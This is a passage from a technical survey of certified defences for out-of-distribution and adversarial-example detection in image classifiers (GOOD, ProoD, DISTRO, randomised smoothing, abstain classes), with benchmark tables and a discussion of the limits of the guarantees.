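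They reported almost no loss of accuracy, since the same kind of network also reached 90.1% on CIFAR-10 with normal training. But that network is fairly shallow, which keeps the intervals narrow, and standard deeper networks reach about 95%.

### A separate certified detector

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) avoided this loss with ProoD, which leaves the classifier uncertified. A small second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q(x) that an input is ordinary, and training with interval bounds keeps q low around outliers. The combined probability of class y is

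p(y|x) = q(x) · p_in(y|x) + (1 − q(x))/K.

Even if an attacker drives the classifier's confidence to 100%, the combined confidence can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. With ten classes, if q is at most 0.3 for every perturbation within the attacker's budget, the cap is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37. The classifier can be any network, because the proof depends only on the discriminator.

ProoD also fixes high confidence far from the data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU units feeding it have non-negative outputs. As those outputs grow, q falls towards zero and the combined confidence approaches 1/K. The proof requires at least one output to keep growing, as one did in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

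The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. All methods that train on outliers used the same collection of small web pictures. "GOOD, 80%" is the version that applies the cap to 80% of the training outliers.

| Detector | Classifier accuracy | CIFAR-100 outliers: clean | CIFAR-100: attacked | CIFAR-100: certified | SVHN outliers: clean | SVHN: attacked | SVHN: certified |
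|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.938 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 0.961 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.992 | 0.004 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% | 90.1% | 0.872 | 0.639 | 0.425 | 0.942 | 0.674 | 0.375 |
| GOOD, 100% | 90.1% | 0.707 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.749 | 0.566 | 0.563 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.610 | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.655 |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 0.960 | 0.439 | 0.419 | 0.995 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

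ProoD matches outlier exposure on clean pictures and adds a guarantee, with no real loss of accuracy. Its attacked and certified figures differ by at most two points, so the true worst case is known almost exactly. But those worst cases are below 0.5, so a disguised outlier usually looks more familiar to the detector than an ordinary picture does.

The discriminator alone has a stronger guarantee but is poor at recognising unaltered outliers. It also tends to give ordinary pictures a low q, so Meinke and colleagues shift its output upward before training the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the shift multiplies the odds that an input is ordinary by about 20. A q of 0.3 becomes 0.90, which raises the cap on confidence from 0.37 to 0.91.

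A cap of 0.91 on an outlier's confidence still raises the certified AUROC, because it puts the outlier below an ordinary picture with a confidence of 0.99. But it doesn't guarantee that a detector with a threshold of 0.8 will reject the outlier. In a version of ProoD trained on a different collection of outliers, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary pictures also accepted 48% of unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures. An attack raised this to 99.7%, close to the proven upper limit of 99.9%, so ProoD provides practically no protection against disguised CIFAR-100 pictures at that threshold.

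The guarantee was stronger on larger images. On a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, ProoD's classifier accuracy was 97.3%. With flowers as outliers, its clean AUROC was 0.969 and its certified AUROC was 0.575. With aircraft, they were 0.998 and 0.674. On CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, ProoD's certified AUROC was only 0.173. GOOD could not be trained successfully on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy stayed below 25%.

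Meinke and colleagues also retested ATOM, an uncertified defence trained on perturbed outliers. Its developers had reported nearly perfect detection at a budget of 8/255, but a new attack reduced its AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers to 0.144 with less than a third of that budget. A new attack can't overturn a certified bound in this way.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees under the L2 norm for any classifier, including large networks whose interval bounds would be useless. It averages the classifier's probabilities over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. If two inputs are close relative to the size of the noise, their noisy copies largely overlap, so their averages can't differ much.

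Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, applied this to OOD detection. They showed that when the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input a distance r changes any averaged probability by at most

√(2/π) · r/σ.

With σ = 0.12 and r = 0.05, the limit is 0.33, so an attacker could raise an outlier's averaged confidence from 0.40 to at most 0.73.

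In practice, the guarantee is only probabilistic, because nobody can average over every possible noise pattern. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies slow prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

Franco and colleagues' own detector, DISTRO, adds a denoiser to ProoD. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures, and it cleans each input before classification. These are their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over several sets of outliers:

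| Detector | Classifier accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC, L∞ 0.01 | Certified AUROC, L∞ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 0.988 | 0.379 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% | 90.1% | 0.931 | 0.781 | 0.575 |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.642 | 0.596 |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 |

DISTRO has almost the same certified L∞ result as ProoD because it uses the same discriminator. Its much higher AUROC under attack may not reflect greater robustness. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, so a better attack might bring that AUROC closer to 0.595.

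They also report a "guaranteed" L2 AUROC of 0.890 for DISTRO and 0.524 for ProoD, but these figures don't measure the worst case. Their certification method works only when the averaged confidence is above one half, and they gave all other pictures a score of zero. An outlier with a confidence of 0.45 therefore counts as highly suspicious, even though nothing has been proved about its altered versions. By the limit above, an attacker might raise its confidence to 0.78 with a change of only 0.05.

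The figures also include guarantees for any radius above zero, and they use the highest possible confidence for ordinary pictures as well as outliers. A fairer test would fix one radius, add the limit to every outlier's averaged confidence, and leave ordinary pictures at their actual scores.

### Certified detection of adversarial examples

A certified classifier can also detect adversarial examples. Wong and Kolter (2017) noted in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that such a system will catch every adversarial example within the perturbation limit it is certified for, though it may also flag some ordinary inputs.

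The system works like Chen and colleagues' stability check, but it uses a proof instead of a search. It accepts a picture only if it can prove that every picture within ε gets the same label, so an altered picture that it accepts must have the same label as the original. It rejects everything else, including ordinary pictures whose bounds are too loose to prove this.

In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) instead trained a network with an extra "abstain" class. A picture is certified if the bounds show that, for every allowed change, either the true class or the abstain class has a higher logit than every wrong class. This is easier to prove than that the true class always has the highest logit, because the true class can meet the condition for some changes and the abstain class for others.

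Training combines three losses. One rewards correct answers on clean pictures, another rewards them under the worst allowed change, and the third rewards either a correct answer or abstention under that change. Interval bounds provide the worst cases for the last two. The weights on the losses set the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

Tramèr compared the results with those of a certified classifier that can't abstain, tested at half the budget. His reduction between detection and classification predicts similar accuracy at that budget.

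| Budget for the detector | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified classifier at half that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The close match fits the theory, but Tramèr considers the reduction less meaningful for certified systems because it does not account for computing time. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every allowed change to an input.

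The table's last entry is the classifier's result at 8/255, so the option to abstain raised certified accuracy there from 33% to 37%. Chen and colleagues' stability check reached 56.7% robust accuracy with detection at the same budget, but only against the attacks they tried. The 20-point difference may come partly from loose bounds and the demands of certified training, and partly from attacks they did not find.

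*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to several abstain classes. Adding more classes alone didn't help, because the network assigned all the adversarial examples to a few of them. An extra training term that spread the examples more evenly improved certified accuracy without reducing standard accuracy.

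### What the guarantees leave out

Certified detectors for CIFAR-10 outliers mostly use a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 colour levels out of 255, while the attacks in earlier sections often allowed 8. Meinke and colleagues raised the budget to 8/255 for the version of ProoD trained on the different collection of outliers, without retraining it. Its certified AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers, which was already weak, fell modestly from 0.461 to 0.392.

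A guarantee for one norm can also give almost no protection under another. An L∞ budget of 0.01 allows an L2 change of up to 0.55 in a CIFAR-10 image if the attacker alters every colour value. But an attacker who changes a single colour value by 0.05 makes an L2 change of only 0.05 and still exceeds the L∞ budget fivefold, so the proof no longer applies.

Each interval bound also covers only the altered versions of one particular outlier. A certified AUROC summarises many such proofs for a test set, but is no guarantee for untested kinds of outlier. GOOD and ProoD did give useful bounds for outliers unlike those in their training data, which is experimental evidence that the protection extends to new kinds. The protection varies by kind of outlier, with ProoD's certified AUROC in the version just mentioned ranging from 0.350 for uniform random noise to 0.822 for crops from the LSUN photograph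 set.

The guarantees of GOOD and ProoD also cover only outliers. They limit how familiar an outlier can look, but an attacker can still alter an ordinary picture to make the system reject or misclassify it. Protecting ordinary pictures usually lowers accuracy more, because the network has to give the same answer under every small change to each one. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 classifier certified with interval bounds at 2/255 that was 71.2% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 90.1% for GOOD.

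Meinke and colleagues combined the two kinds of protection by attaching ProoD's discriminator to an adversarially trained classifier with a robust accuracy of 58.5% at 8/255. The discriminator lowers confidence but never changes the top-ranked class, so robust accuracy stayed the same. Detection of both clean and attacked outliers improved in every comparison but one, where the clean AUROC fell by 0.001. The combined system has a mathematical guarantee against attacked outliers, but only experiments support its resistance to attacks on ordinary pictures.
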